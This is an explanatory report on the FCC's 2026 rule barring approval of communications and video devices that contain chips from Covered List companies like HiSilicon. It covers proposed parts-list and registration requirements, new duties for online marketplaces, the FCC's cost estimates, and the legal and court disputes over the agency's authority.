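The FCC proposed that suppliers register every SDoC device and receive a number for it, which the agency would publish. In 1996 it had rejected such filings as an unnecessary burden, saying they added no assurance if a competent laboratory had measured the device properly. The FCC now says it can't presume that laboratories are competent. It reports that over the past year it took action to remove 28 entities from the authorization system for improper conduct or security risks.

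Officials would learn from registration alone that a camera exists, but not who made its processor. The FCC therefore asked whether suppliers should file bills of materials for these devices as well.

#### Faster revocation and someone to hold responsible

In cases that don't already qualify for the shortened procedure, the FCC has to revoke an approval the same way it revokes a radio station's licence, with a hearing unless the holder waives it. This system is more than 70 years old. The FCC proposed using the shortened procedure for any deliberate false statement in an application, and asked whether to use it for every revocation that involves covered equipment. For other cases, it asked whether to provide only the minimum that federal law requires, which is written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it. It also asked whether this would weaken the rights of approval holders.

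Another proposal would require every certified device to have a responsible party in the United States, as SDoC already does. If the manufacturer is abroad, the importer would usually be that party and would share full liability with the manufacturer. This would give the FCC a party whose documents, witnesses and money it could reach. When the agency raised this idea earlier, the only company to comment was Hytera US, the American arm of a company on the FCC's Covered List, and it supported the idea.

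Finally, the FCC asked whether approvals should expire, perhaps after ten years. Approvals now last indefinitely unless the FCC acts against them, including those for older devices with HiSilicon chips.

### The dispute over parts lists

The US Semiconductor Industry Association opposes mandatory bills of materials. According to Lai, it argues that a complete hardware list could expose trade secrets and would heavily burden chip companies, whose supply chains involve very many parts. The wireless association CTIA, the Consumer Technology Association and the National Retail Federation had earlier raised concerns about the cost of checking components.

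The trade secret objection is serious if competitors could read the parts lists, because a complete list shows which suppliers a company relies on and how it built its product. The FCC asked whether the lists would help inform consumers, which suggests it is at least considering publishing them. It could instead let companies file them confidentially, as it suggested for the brand names of rebranded products.

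On the burden, the FCC notes that free tools can generate software lists automatically, and it estimates that about half of the equipment submitted for approval already meets the proposed requirements. But in its own order, the FCC declined to ban every component from listed companies partly because manufacturers would have to trace "thousands of inputs" through global supply chains. A list that names the producer of every component would require the same tracing, which is a good argument that the requirements would be burdensome.

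Long lists are also likely to contain mistakes. Suppose a camera has 30 digital parts and the supplier's answer about each is correct 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is correct is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74 percent

About one list in four would then have at least one error. Most errors would be harmless, such as naming the wrong American chipmaker, but the FCC would have to distinguish them from lies before punishing anyone.

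The semiconductor association would prefer companies to certify their compliance through a framework for managing supply-chain risk, without listing every chip and part. This would protect trade secrets and reduce paperwork. It might also encourage better checks than today's bare statement does, depending on what the framework required. But the FCC would not get the main advantage of a bill of materials, a list it can compare with the parts inside an opened device. A confidential list of only the logic-bearing parts would keep that advantage and meet some of the industry's objections.

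The comment deadlines passed in September. The FCC had not adopted the proposals by 27 October, when Wiley's lawyers described one part of the package, the permanent rules on changes to previously approved equipment, as pending.

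## What changes for device makers, online shops and owners, and at what cost?

The component rule changes little for people who already own a camera with a HiSilicon chip. It mainly burdens companies that want to sell new models. The July order also gives online marketplaces new duties, which account for almost all of the costs the FCC expressed in dollars.

### Owners and models already on sale

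Owners may keep using their devices. FDD (2026) considers this a gap, and wrote in an August comment to the FCC that thousands of approved devices containing parts from listed companies remain installed across the country and pose a critical threat. If FDD meant individual devices, the true number is surely much higher, since HiSilicon has shipped more than 500 million camera chips worldwide.

Companies may also keep importing and selling models approved before 13 October 2026. In 2027, a shop could lawfully sell a newly made dashboard camera containing the chip that got the two products banned, if the FCC had approved that model in 2025. Approvals don't expire, so these sales could continue for years.

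### What happens when the maker changes an approved model

Most electronic products change over the years, because suppliers discontinue parts and programmers find bugs. The FCC's rules therefore allow "permissive changes", which a company can make without getting a whole new approval, and the most minor kind needs no filing.

In July the FCC clarified that a company may not make permissive changes to a device if the rules already bar it from authorization or would bar it after the change. A company clearly may not replace an American processor with one from HiSilicon. It is less clear whether a company may make a permissive change to a camera that has always had a HiSilicon processor if it only wants to replace a discontinued memory chip with one from Samsung.

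Read strictly, the rule forbids this change too. A new application for the same camera would fail today, so the camera is arguably a device that the rules already bar. But the FCC wrote that it won't treat a device as prohibited "unless the modification itself renders equipment 'covered'", and a Samsung memory chip doesn't do that. The FCC also said that the component rule doesn't affect earlier approvals, which supports allowing the change. A cautious manufacturer would ask OET before changing the part.

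Software updates raise the same problem, because the FCC treats security updates as permissive changes. The drone maker DJI warned that blocking updates would make its products less safe. MEMA, which represents vehicle suppliers, asked the FCC to exempt routine wireless updates, including those that fix safety defects during a recall. The FCC answered that limited waivers could address such concerns, as they already do for drones and routers.

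Those waivers don't mention cameras. On the strict reading, the maker of an older camera with a HiSilicon chip could not lawfully send its customers a security fix. That would be perverse, because the flaws researchers found in HiSilicon-based video encoders in 2020 were in software and needed such fixes. The FCC has proposed to allow basic software and hardware updates even for covered equipment, which could resolve the problem. Until then, companies can request waivers, and *Covered List Roundup* takes the October waiver for a robotics product as a sign that OET will keep considering them.

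The requirement is stricter for listed companies, which must apply for full certification to make any change to a product, even one the Covered List doesn't restrict.

### New models need a different chip

A new communications or video surveillance device with a HiSilicon chip can no longer get approval unless its application was already pending. Its maker has to redesign it without the chip, which is much harder when the chip is a camera's main processor than when it is a minor part.

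The first obstacle is that a maker switching from a HiSilicon processor to one from another company, such as Qualcomm, usually needs a new circuit board, because the chips have different connections and power needs. The Hi3516CV610 also has built-in working memory, so a replacement without it would need a separate memory chip.

The software usually takes longer. HiSilicon's drivers work only with its own chips, so engineers have to move the camera's program to another company's development kit and get the image sensor working with it. They then have to retune the picture, because each chip corrects colour, noise and exposure differently. A dashboard camera must record readable number plates at night and in low sun, so tuning it takes many test drives. If the camera detects faces or tired drivers, engineers also have to convert the neural networks for the new NPU and check that they work as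 well as before.

Finally, the maker has to test the new design for heat, reliability and radio emissions, and apply for certification. The whole project can easily take several months.

A made-up example shows who would feel the cost most. If a redesign costs $200,000, a company that sells 500,000 cameras pays 40 cents per camera:

$200,000 ÷ 500,000 = $0.40

A company that sells 5,000 devices pays $40 per device, which could be more than its profit on each one. Small companies can avoid some of this work by buying a finished camera module with a permitted chip, but they then depend on their supplier to have done the redesign. Companies that also sell abroad could keep HiSilicon's chip for other markets, but they would then have to maintain two versions of the same product.

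No further ban under the component rule appears to have become public by early December 2026. The rule may still have affected more than two products, because a certification body can reject an application without a press release, and a manufacturer that replaces its chip before applying isn't counted.

### The June 2026 import ban on older equipment

Under its October 2025 order, the FCC can also stop further imports and marketing of covered equipment it has already approved, while leaving the approval in force. To do so, it must give public notice, take comments and find that the restriction is in the public interest.

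The FCC first used this power against older equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone trade blog, the FCC opened the proceeding on 27 March 2026, took comments until 6 May and announced the ban on 26 June. Imports and sales had to stop in July. The ban covers equipment added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier, so it excludes DJI's drones and foreign-made routers, which the FCC listed later.

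FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) praises the decision for closing a loophole, but wrongly describes it as revoking the old approvals. Federal law prohibits using an unauthorized device as well as selling one, so revocation could have made it illegal for people to use Hikvision cameras they already own. The decision lets owners keep using their equipment, as DroneXL explains.

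The June ban almost certainly doesn't cover another brand's camera just because it contains a HiSilicon chip. Huawei didn't produce the camera, and in June the FCC had not yet adopted any rule about processors. The cut-off date doesn't protect the camera, because Huawei has been on the Covered List since 2021. In July, the FCC confirmed that companies could continue to import and sell approved devices with listed companies' chips.

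Two kinds of product are less safe from the bans. A camera that Dahua built and another company sells under its own name still counts as Dahua's equipment. Huawei's radio modules are covered equipment in their own right, so the June ban should stop imports of them. An importer of laptops or meters that contain these modules would have reason to seek advice.

The FCC might later extend the ban to other brands' devices with listed chips. To do so, it would need another notice, comment period and public-interest finding. It would probably also have to argue that a camera with a HiSilicon chip is itself covered equipment, whereas in July it found only that such a camera poses similar risks. DroneXL points out that the June proceeding took just three months and that the FCC had described its limit on newer listings as applying "currently". Companies with large stocks of older HiSilicon cameras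 therefore can't count on selling them indefinitely.

### What online marketplaces must do

More than 70 percent of consumer electronics sales happen online, often through a marketplace such as Amazon or eBay that lists other companies' goods. The July order makes these marketplaces responsible for the devices they list.

#### When a marketplace counts as a seller

The FCC's ban on marketing unauthorized devices covers offering them for sale. The FCC decided that a marketplace offers a device for sale when it lists a third party's product. It also amended its definition of marketing to include listing a device while providing any of several services, such as storing it, processing the order, packing it or billing the customer. The marketplace doesn't have to own the device. A delivery company that only carries the parcel is exempt.

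The National Retail Federation and several other trade groups argued that a platform can't sell something it never owns. The FCC replied that auctioneers and consignment shops do so all the time. It also pointed out that in a 2024 decision, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treated Amazon as a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for others. Amazon is challenging that decision in court.

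A marketplace can break the rule without knowing that a device is unauthorized. Industry groups asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee that companies which take reasonable precautions won't face penalties. The FCC refused, but said it was unlikely to pursue a marketplace that had made reasonable checks and then broken the rule once, though it noted that this statement isn't binding. It would look for measures such as screening listings for valid FCC IDs, requiring sellers to vouch for their information and quickly removing suspicious products.

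#### When a listing must show an FCC ID

Marketplaces must also display the FCC ID of certified devices at the online point of sale. How much they have to check depends on their contact with the product:

| The marketplace's role | What it must check | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the device itself, owns it or has physical access to it | The ID is valid and belongs to that product | 180 days |
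| Only hosts another seller's listing | The ID is valid, and the seller certifies that its information is accurate | 270 days |

The component rule took effect on 13 October, 30 days after publication, so these deadlines should fall in March and June 2027. Lerman Senter likewise expects the display requirement to start after about six or nine months.

There are four main exceptions:

- Devices authorized through the SDoC route have no FCC ID to show.
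- Older listings are exempt until someone changes their content, for example the description or pictures. A new price doesn't count.
- Small third-party sellers are exempt if they fall below the threshold in a 2022 consumer protection law, roughly 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue a year. This exception doesn't cover goods that the marketplace handles itself.
- Used devices are exempt if a retail customer has bought them before and the seller doesn't market them as new.

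eBay had told the FCC that used and refurbished goods made up 40 percent of its sales. It also objected that it had no good way to display information about SDoC devices, and asked for 12 to 18 months to prepare and for protection when it reasonably relied on what sellers told it. It got the exceptions for used goods and SDoC devices, but only nine months at most and no safe harbour.

The NRF's group also argued that platforms have no reliable way to check FCC compliance for millions of products. The FCC answered that the group had praised Operation Clean Carts, a voluntary campaign in which platforms removed some three million illegal listings in six months. This reply is weak because removing listings for plainly illegal products is much easier than confirming that every remaining product is legal.

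The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large internet companies, objected that a marketplace can look up whether an FCC ID exists but can't check at scale whether it belongs to the listed product. The FCC conceded that its tools had limits, told its Office of Engineering and Technology (OET) to modernise the database, and dropped the matching requirement for platforms that never handle the goods. A dishonest seller on such a platform could still copy a valid ID from another camera.

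Shoppers can use an FCC ID to see the photographs in a device's approval file before they buy, though the ID doesn't show who made the chips. It also helps officials find listings for a banned model. The FCC is already asking whether to end the exceptions for small sellers and used goods, and whether to require SDoC information as well.

### The FCC's estimate of costs and benefits

The FCC estimates that the July order will cost at most $300 million upfront and less than $40 million a year after that. Over five years, this comes to $489 million in present value at a 3 percent annual discount rate. The FCC's calculations cover only the display of FCC IDs, although it presents the results as the costs of the whole order.

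The one-time figure is for changing the marketplaces' computer systems. The FCC assumed that each marketplace would need about 2,040 hours of work, mostly by programmers, at a cost of $191,333. It multiplied this by 1,500 marketplaces, a hundred times the number of the largest platforms it had identified:

1,500 × $191,333 ≈ $287 million

The annual figure is for sellers who add IDs to their listings. Starting from Amazon's 1.1 million active US sellers, the FCC estimated that 426,420 sellers nationwide offer electronics. It assumed that each would update ten listings a year, at ten minutes per listing and $51.58 an hour:

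426,420 × 10 × (10 ÷ 60) × $51.58 ≈ $36.7 million

The FCC published a slightly higher figure, $37.4 million, but the difference doesn't affect its conclusion. Both estimates are probably too high for what they cover, because they ignore the exceptions for small sellers and older listings.

The FCC gave no dollar figure for replacing chips. This is a serious omission, because it wrote that most compliance costs would come from redesigning products and substituting components. Rounding $287 million up to $300 million leaves only $13 million for other one-time costs. If each redesign cost $200,000, a made-up figure, 65 new camera designs would use up the $13 million.

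The FCC expects few redesigns because it believes that listed companies have a small share of the US market and that many manufacturers have already moved away from them. The federal purchasing bans make the move away plausible, but the evidence for the small market share is weak. The agency cites a list of leading makers of optical transceivers, which are parts for fibre-optic networks, and a ranking of countries by their chip exports to the United States. Neither measures HiSilicon's share of camera chips, and the export figures also leave out chips that arrive inside finished cameras.

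The FCC claims that the benefits could exceed $1 billion a year, but it doesn't quantify any benefits in its summary table. It reasons that preventing even 1 percent of malicious cyber activity would save hundreds of millions of dollars. One of its sources, a 2018 White House report, estimated the damage from that activity at $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, so 1 percent would be about $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

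The order's estimated costs average about $98 million a year over five years. To cover them, it would have to prevent cyber damage each year equal to roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the damage in 2016. That seems a small share, but the FCC doesn't estimate how much cyber damage involves listed companies' chips. If almost none does, the order might not prevent even that much. The calculation is also little help in judging the component rule in particular, because the costs it includes come from displaying FCC IDs.

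### Two other cost figures

The FCC has also proposed refusing devices with other parts or software from listed companies, which it tentatively estimates would cost under $50 million a year. It shows no calculation. The estimate appears in the discussion of software and firmware, just after the FCC asks what it would cost to switch to other suppliers' software and components. It doesn't cover the chip ban already in force. The FCC gives a separate estimate for the proposed parts lists, with the hardware list costing up to $10,000 per device.

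A cost of less than $50 million a year is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. When the FCC explained why it had not already banned every part from listed companies, it predicted extensive redesigns, higher prices and possible shortages.

At the other extreme, CCIA (2026) estimates that the government's Covered List actions in 2026 could cost American businesses $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its pending proposals. CCIA contrasts this with the FCC's figure of $489 million, which covers only the July order. CCIA attributes about $4.4 billion of its own total to the bans on whole categories of foreign-made products, such as routers and drones.

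CCIA's members buy and sell much of this equipment, so it has an interest in low estimates of risk and high estimates of cost. Even so, its proposal would leave the component rule and every restriction on named companies unchanged. It would limit the bans on foreign-made products to those made in adversary countries, which CCIA estimates would save $4.3 billion.

### Security or industrial policy

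The dispute over cost is partly about the FCC's purpose. Critics suspect that the agency is using the Covered List to bring manufacturing to the United States, and some of its supporters would see nothing wrong with that. *Tip of the Spear*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), describes the FCC as leading a "security-driven industrial policy". It calls the Covered List fast, flexible and hard to undo in court, which makes the list attractive to officials who want to reshape supply chains well beyond telecommunications.

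*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), published four days after the HiSilicon bans, describes a shift from restricting specific high-risk suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign-produced technology. Kuhu Badgi, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers what that shift means for domestic businesses as well as for national security.

Carr defended the Covered List process at a press conference on 30 September, saying it was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). FDD also sees the FCC's new role as a gain for security, especially because the Commerce Department has been loosening its export controls.

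The critics' best evidence concerns the bans on foreign-made products. Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), a post on a CCIA-run blog, asks why a router from a trusted company in Japan or Mexico should face the same restriction as one from ZTE. If the only concern were Chinese espionage, a ban on Chinese routers would be enough. Applicants for exemptions usually have to commit to manufacturing in the United States, which also points to industrial policy. The FCC acknowledges that some recent listings rest on worries about dependence on foreign suppliers rather than any direct compromise of communications.

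One security argument for this approach is that a country that can't make its own routers could lose access to them in a war, even if every router it imports is trustworthy. But that argument justifies paying more for domestic production, so the public should be able to see the price. Scott Wallsten (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the FCC handled Huawei and ZTE better between 2019 and 2022, with a more targeted and deliberate process than it used for the router ban.

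The component rule resembles that older approach. The FCC adopted it after a public comment period, and it depends on which company a chip comes from, not where the chip was made. A HiSilicon chip would not be allowed even if it were made in Arizona, while a chip from an unlisted company in Shenzhen still is. The rule does little for American chipmakers, who have to compete with other Chinese chipmakers for the orders HiSilicon loses.

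The proposal to refuse devices with any part from a listed company, even a screw, would be harder to defend on security grounds alone, because a screw can't be used for spying. The FCC asks whether depending on listed companies for parts is itself a national security risk. In support, it quotes the president's National Security Strategy, which says the country must never depend on an outside power for "core components".

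## Does the FCC have the legal power to ban a device over a component?

The FCC has a plausible legal basis for the component rule, but no court has ruled on it. Congress gave the agency specific instructions only for equipment on the Covered List. For other devices, the FCC has to rely on broad powers over radio equipment that Congress granted decades earlier for other reasons.

The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required the FCC to stop approving "equipment that is on the list". A dashboard camera from an unlisted company isn't on the list, even if it contains a HiSilicon chip. The FCC has no power to add equipment to the list on its own initiative.

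Opponents could argue that the component rule does indirectly what the FCC may not do directly. The agency decided that a device with a listed company's chip is about as risky as a listed device, and it now refuses to authorize either. Its best reply is that a device with such a chip stays off the list and so avoids the other consequences of listing. For example, the Secure Networks Act's ban on spending certain federal subsidies on listed equipment doesn't apply to a camera merely because of its chip.

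### What Congress approved in 2021

In the July order, the FCC calls the component rule "generally consistent with" the Secure Networks Act and the Secure Equipment Act. It doesn't claim that either law requires the rule. It reasons that Congress wanted to keep out devices whose security had been compromised by listed companies, and that a company can compromise a device's security by supplying an important part.

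This is a fair description of what Congress wanted, but an agency also needs legal power to act. When Congress passed the 2021 Act, it cited the FCC's pending proposal by docket number. This helps the FCC because the agency had claimed in that proposal that its older powers let it refuse equipment on national security grounds. The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026), filed that April in a related case, argues that Congress thereby ratified the claim, or approved it after the fact. The brief concedes that the Act "is not phrased as an explicit grant of authority".

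The 2021 proposal mentioned components, but only those that were themselves covered equipment. The July order also covers parts that the FCC could never authorize on their own, so the ratification argument supports a general power to consider security more strongly than a power to refuse unlisted devices.

Hikvision, which is challenging an earlier FCC order, argues that the 2021 Act would have been pointless if the FCC could already refuse any risky device. The FCC's lawyers answer that Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt before a lawsuit.

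### The older powers over radio devices

The FCC's main legal basis is the Communications Act of 1934. Section 302, which Congress added in 1968, lets the FCC make "reasonable regulations", consistent with the public interest, to govern "the interference potential of devices" that can emit enough radio energy to disrupt radio communications. The July order's summary of the FCC's authority describes Section 302 as a power to regulate "radio frequency devices" and leaves out "interference potential", though the order quotes those words later.

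Most of the dispute is about those two words. Hikvision argues that they limit the FCC to preventing interference. The FCC argues that they only identify which devices it may regulate, and that it may adopt any reasonable rule for those devices that serves the public interest, including one about national security.

The FCC's reading has a weakness: the rest of the sentence already identifies the devices, so Congress could have left out "interference potential" if that was all the phrase did. A more natural reading is that the FCC regulates how much devices interfere, and that the public interest guides how it does so. In the FCC's favour, the equipment authorization programme rests largely on section 302, and in 2021 Congress told the agency to refuse approvals under that programme for security reasons. A court that reads the two laws together could conclude that the FCC may now consider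 security under section 302.

The FCC also cites three parts of section 303:

- Section 303(g) directs it to encourage the "larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest". The FCC argues that a use of radio isn't effective if the device threatens national security.
- Section 303(e) lets it regulate equipment "with respect to its external effects". The FCC counts effects on national security among these.
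- Section 303(r) lets it make rules that are necessary to carry out the Act.

Sections 303(g) and 303(e) sound narrower in context. Section 303(g) starts with studying new uses for radio and providing for experiments, which is closer to promoting radio than to banning cameras. In Section 303(e), "external effects" is followed by "the purity and sharpness of the emissions" from radio stations, so it could mean only physical effects outside the equipment. The FCC's lawyers point out that Congress joined the two phrases with "and", which normally means they cover different things. Section 303(r) can't justify the rule on its own, because the FCC first has to show which other provision it is carrying out.

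An older Supreme Court decision helps the FCC more than these phrases do. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court held that sections 303(g) and 303(r) "preclude the notion" that the FCC deals only with technical and engineering problems. The case was about radio networks' contracts with stations and came 25 years before section 302 existed, but it still makes it hard to argue that the whole Communications Act is only about interference.

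*American Library Association v. FCC*, a 2005 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, is less helpful to the FCC. The court held that the agency could not regulate what consumer electronics do when they aren't communicating, such as how a digital recorder replays a programme. A camera's main chip does much of its work before the camera transmits anything, and a camera that only writes to a memory card never transmits on purpose.

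The FCC's lawyers argue that the 2005 case was different because the agency is now deciding whether a device that emits radio energy may be imported and sold, which is clearly within its authority. This argument is convincing for a wireless video transmitter, but less so for a camera without a radio, which the FCC can regulate only because its circuits emit a little radio energy as a by-product.

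### Why the rule stops at 9,000 pulses per second

The component rule's threshold is 9,000 pulses per second, the point where the FCC's regulation of interference begins. This ties the rule to section 302. The FCC argues that every part its definition covers generates radio energy and therefore falls within that section. A video processor, for instance, isn't a transmitter, but its circuits switch fast enough to emit some radio energy.

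The threshold helps show that the FCC may regulate chips, but not that it may ban one for a reason unrelated to interference. A HiSilicon processor and an American one may emit the same radio energy, and the rule treats them differently only because of who made them.

The FCC may not need the threshold, because it already regulates the finished camera. Its equipment authorization rules also mention "parts or components" of radio equipment. But an agency can't expand its powers by writing a broader rule, so a court would still look to the statute.

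When the FCC declined to ban every part from a listed company, one of its reasons was that limiting the ban to logic-bearing parts was "more consistent" with its legal authority. A screw emits no radio energy, and neither does software by itself. If the FCC adopts the wider ban it is now considering, opponents can cite this reasoning against it, and the agency would have to argue that its power over the finished device is enough.

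### The wiretap law

The FCC also cites the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). The law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps and to prevent unlawful ones. The FCC argues that its rule helps them by keeping risky equipment away from their networks.

CALEA is the weakest part of the FCC's argument. Its duty covers interception "effected within its switching premises", meaning the places where a phone company routes calls. The July order replaces those words with an ellipsis. A dashboard camera is not in such a place. Hikvision adds that the duty falls on phone companies, not on manufacturers. CALEA might help the FCC defend a ban on network equipment with a Huawei chip, but it does little to justify banning the two products in the October action.

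### What the courts have decided so far

Courts have repeatedly let the FCC consider national security, but never in a case about a component. In *Huawei v. FCC* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the FCC's 2019 rule against spending universal service subsidies on equipment from companies that threaten national security. The court held that assessing security risks to telecommunications networks "falls in the FCC's wheelhouse" and that considering such risks as part of the public interest was nothing new.

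The decision supports the second half of the FCC's argument, that "public interest" includes national security. It is less relevant to section 302, because the case was about how the government spends subsidies. A company that can't get a subsidy can still sell its product to other customers, but without equipment authorization it generally can't sell the product in the United States.

*Hikvision v. FCC* (2024) is closer to the component rule because it was about equipment authorization. Hikvision and Dahua challenged the FCC's 2022 order, arguing that their video equipment didn't belong on the Covered List. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because Congress had "ratified the composition of the list" in the Secure Equipment Act, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. The court therefore upheld the ban on approving the companies' listed equipment.

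That reasoning is hard to apply to the component rule. Congress could ratify a list that existed in 2021, but it has passed no law approving the 2026 rule. The FCC's lawyers also acknowledge that the court "did not directly speak to" the agency's authority under the Communications Act. They argue that the court settled the question by implication, because it could not have upheld the ban if the FCC had lacked the power to adopt it. But the 2021 Act alone was enough to support that ban.

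The companies won on the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which the court rejected as too broad. According to Communications Daily (2024), the court noted that the definition could cover coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners, and that the FCC's lawyers could not name any relevant infrastructure the definition would exclude. The court agreed with the companies that the FCC had interpreted the law as if the word "critical" were not in it. Opponents of the component rule could make a similar argument about "interference potential" in section 302.

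The Supreme Court made such arguments easier in June 2024, when it ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now exercise "their independent judgment". They may still consider the agency's view, but they need not accept it just because it is reasonable. The Fifth Circuit decided the Huawei case under the old approach, so another court might give that decision less weight.

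The rule could survive *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, for example by using the word "reasonable", which appears in section 302. Later in 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in San Francisco, upheld the FCC's power to revoke, on security grounds, China Unicom's permission to provide phone services. The case concerned another part of the Communications Act, but it shows that the FCC can win without the deference courts used to give agencies.

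The FCC also has an advantage on the facts, because courts ask only whether an agency considered the relevant issues and explained its decision reasonably. They are especially reluctant to second-guess judgements about national security. The FCC found that a listed company's chip makes a device about as risky as the company's own products. That finding would probably survive review if the chip were a camera's main processor. A company refused approval over a minor chip, such as one that only runs the status display, would have a better case.

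### Hikvision's second case

Hikvision is challenging the October 2025 order in the D.C. Circuit. Its petition, filed on 3 December 2025, contests only the procedure for stopping imports and sales of equipment the FCC has already approved. It doesn't challenge the order's ban on radio modules, which is the closest precedent for the component rule. Hikvision argues that Congress never gave the FCC the power to pull approved equipment from the market (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*).

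The FCC first argues that the court should dismiss the case because Hikvision lacked standing, as the order had not harmed the company when it sued. The order only created a procedure, and the FCC didn't propose using it against Hikvision's products until March 2026. Hikvision says customers had already postponed projects. The FCC answers that the company named no such customers and that earlier restrictions could have caused any lost sales.

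If the court reaches the main question, its ruling could affect much more than existing approvals. Hikvision argues that the FCC may regulate devices only to prevent interference. The FCC's lawyers point out that this argument would apply equally to new approvals.

The court heard the case on 6 October 2026, a week before the component rule took effect. The judges "did not seem persuaded" by Hikvision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to how they will rule, and no decision appears to have become public by early December. The consequences for the component rule depend on the court's reasons:

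| Possible ruling | Likely effect on the component rule |
|---|---|
| Hikvision had no standing | None, because the question of authority stays open |
| The 2021 Act lets the FCC limit approvals of listed equipment | Limited support, because the rule covers unlisted devices |
| Sections 302 and 303 let the FCC consider national security | Strong support |
| The FCC may not limit existing approvals, for reasons specific to them | Little, because the rule applies to new approvals |
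| Sections 302 and 303 cover only interference | The rule loses its main legal basis |

Even the last ruling would leave the ban on Huawei's own new equipment in place, because the 2021 Act expressly requires that ban but not the component rule.

### Challenges to the component rule and the October bans

No lawsuit against the July order or the two October bans appears to have become public by early December 2026. The deadline for challenging the order directly has probably passed, because a petition is due within 60 days of a rule's publication in the Federal Register. For the component rule, that period ended by mid-November.

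A company can still challenge the rule if the FCC uses it to refuse one of the company's products. In the Hikvision case, the FCC's lawyers cite a 1959 decision that allows this kind of challenge. OET, not the full commission, acted against the dashboard camera and the video transmitter, so their makers would have to ask the commission to review the decision before going to court. They would normally have 30 days to request that review. They may have little reason to try, since replacing the chip could be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit.

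A listed company could also challenge its place on the Covered List, since the component rule applies to its chips only while it is listed. The drone maker DJI appealed its listing to the Ninth Circuit in February 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *DJI Asks 9th Circ. To Strike Down FCC 'Covered List' Ruling*). If DJI won and no other entry covered it, other manufacturers could use its chips again. Huawei would have a much harder time, because Congress named it in the 2018 defence law and, according to the D.C. Circuit, ratified the list that included it.
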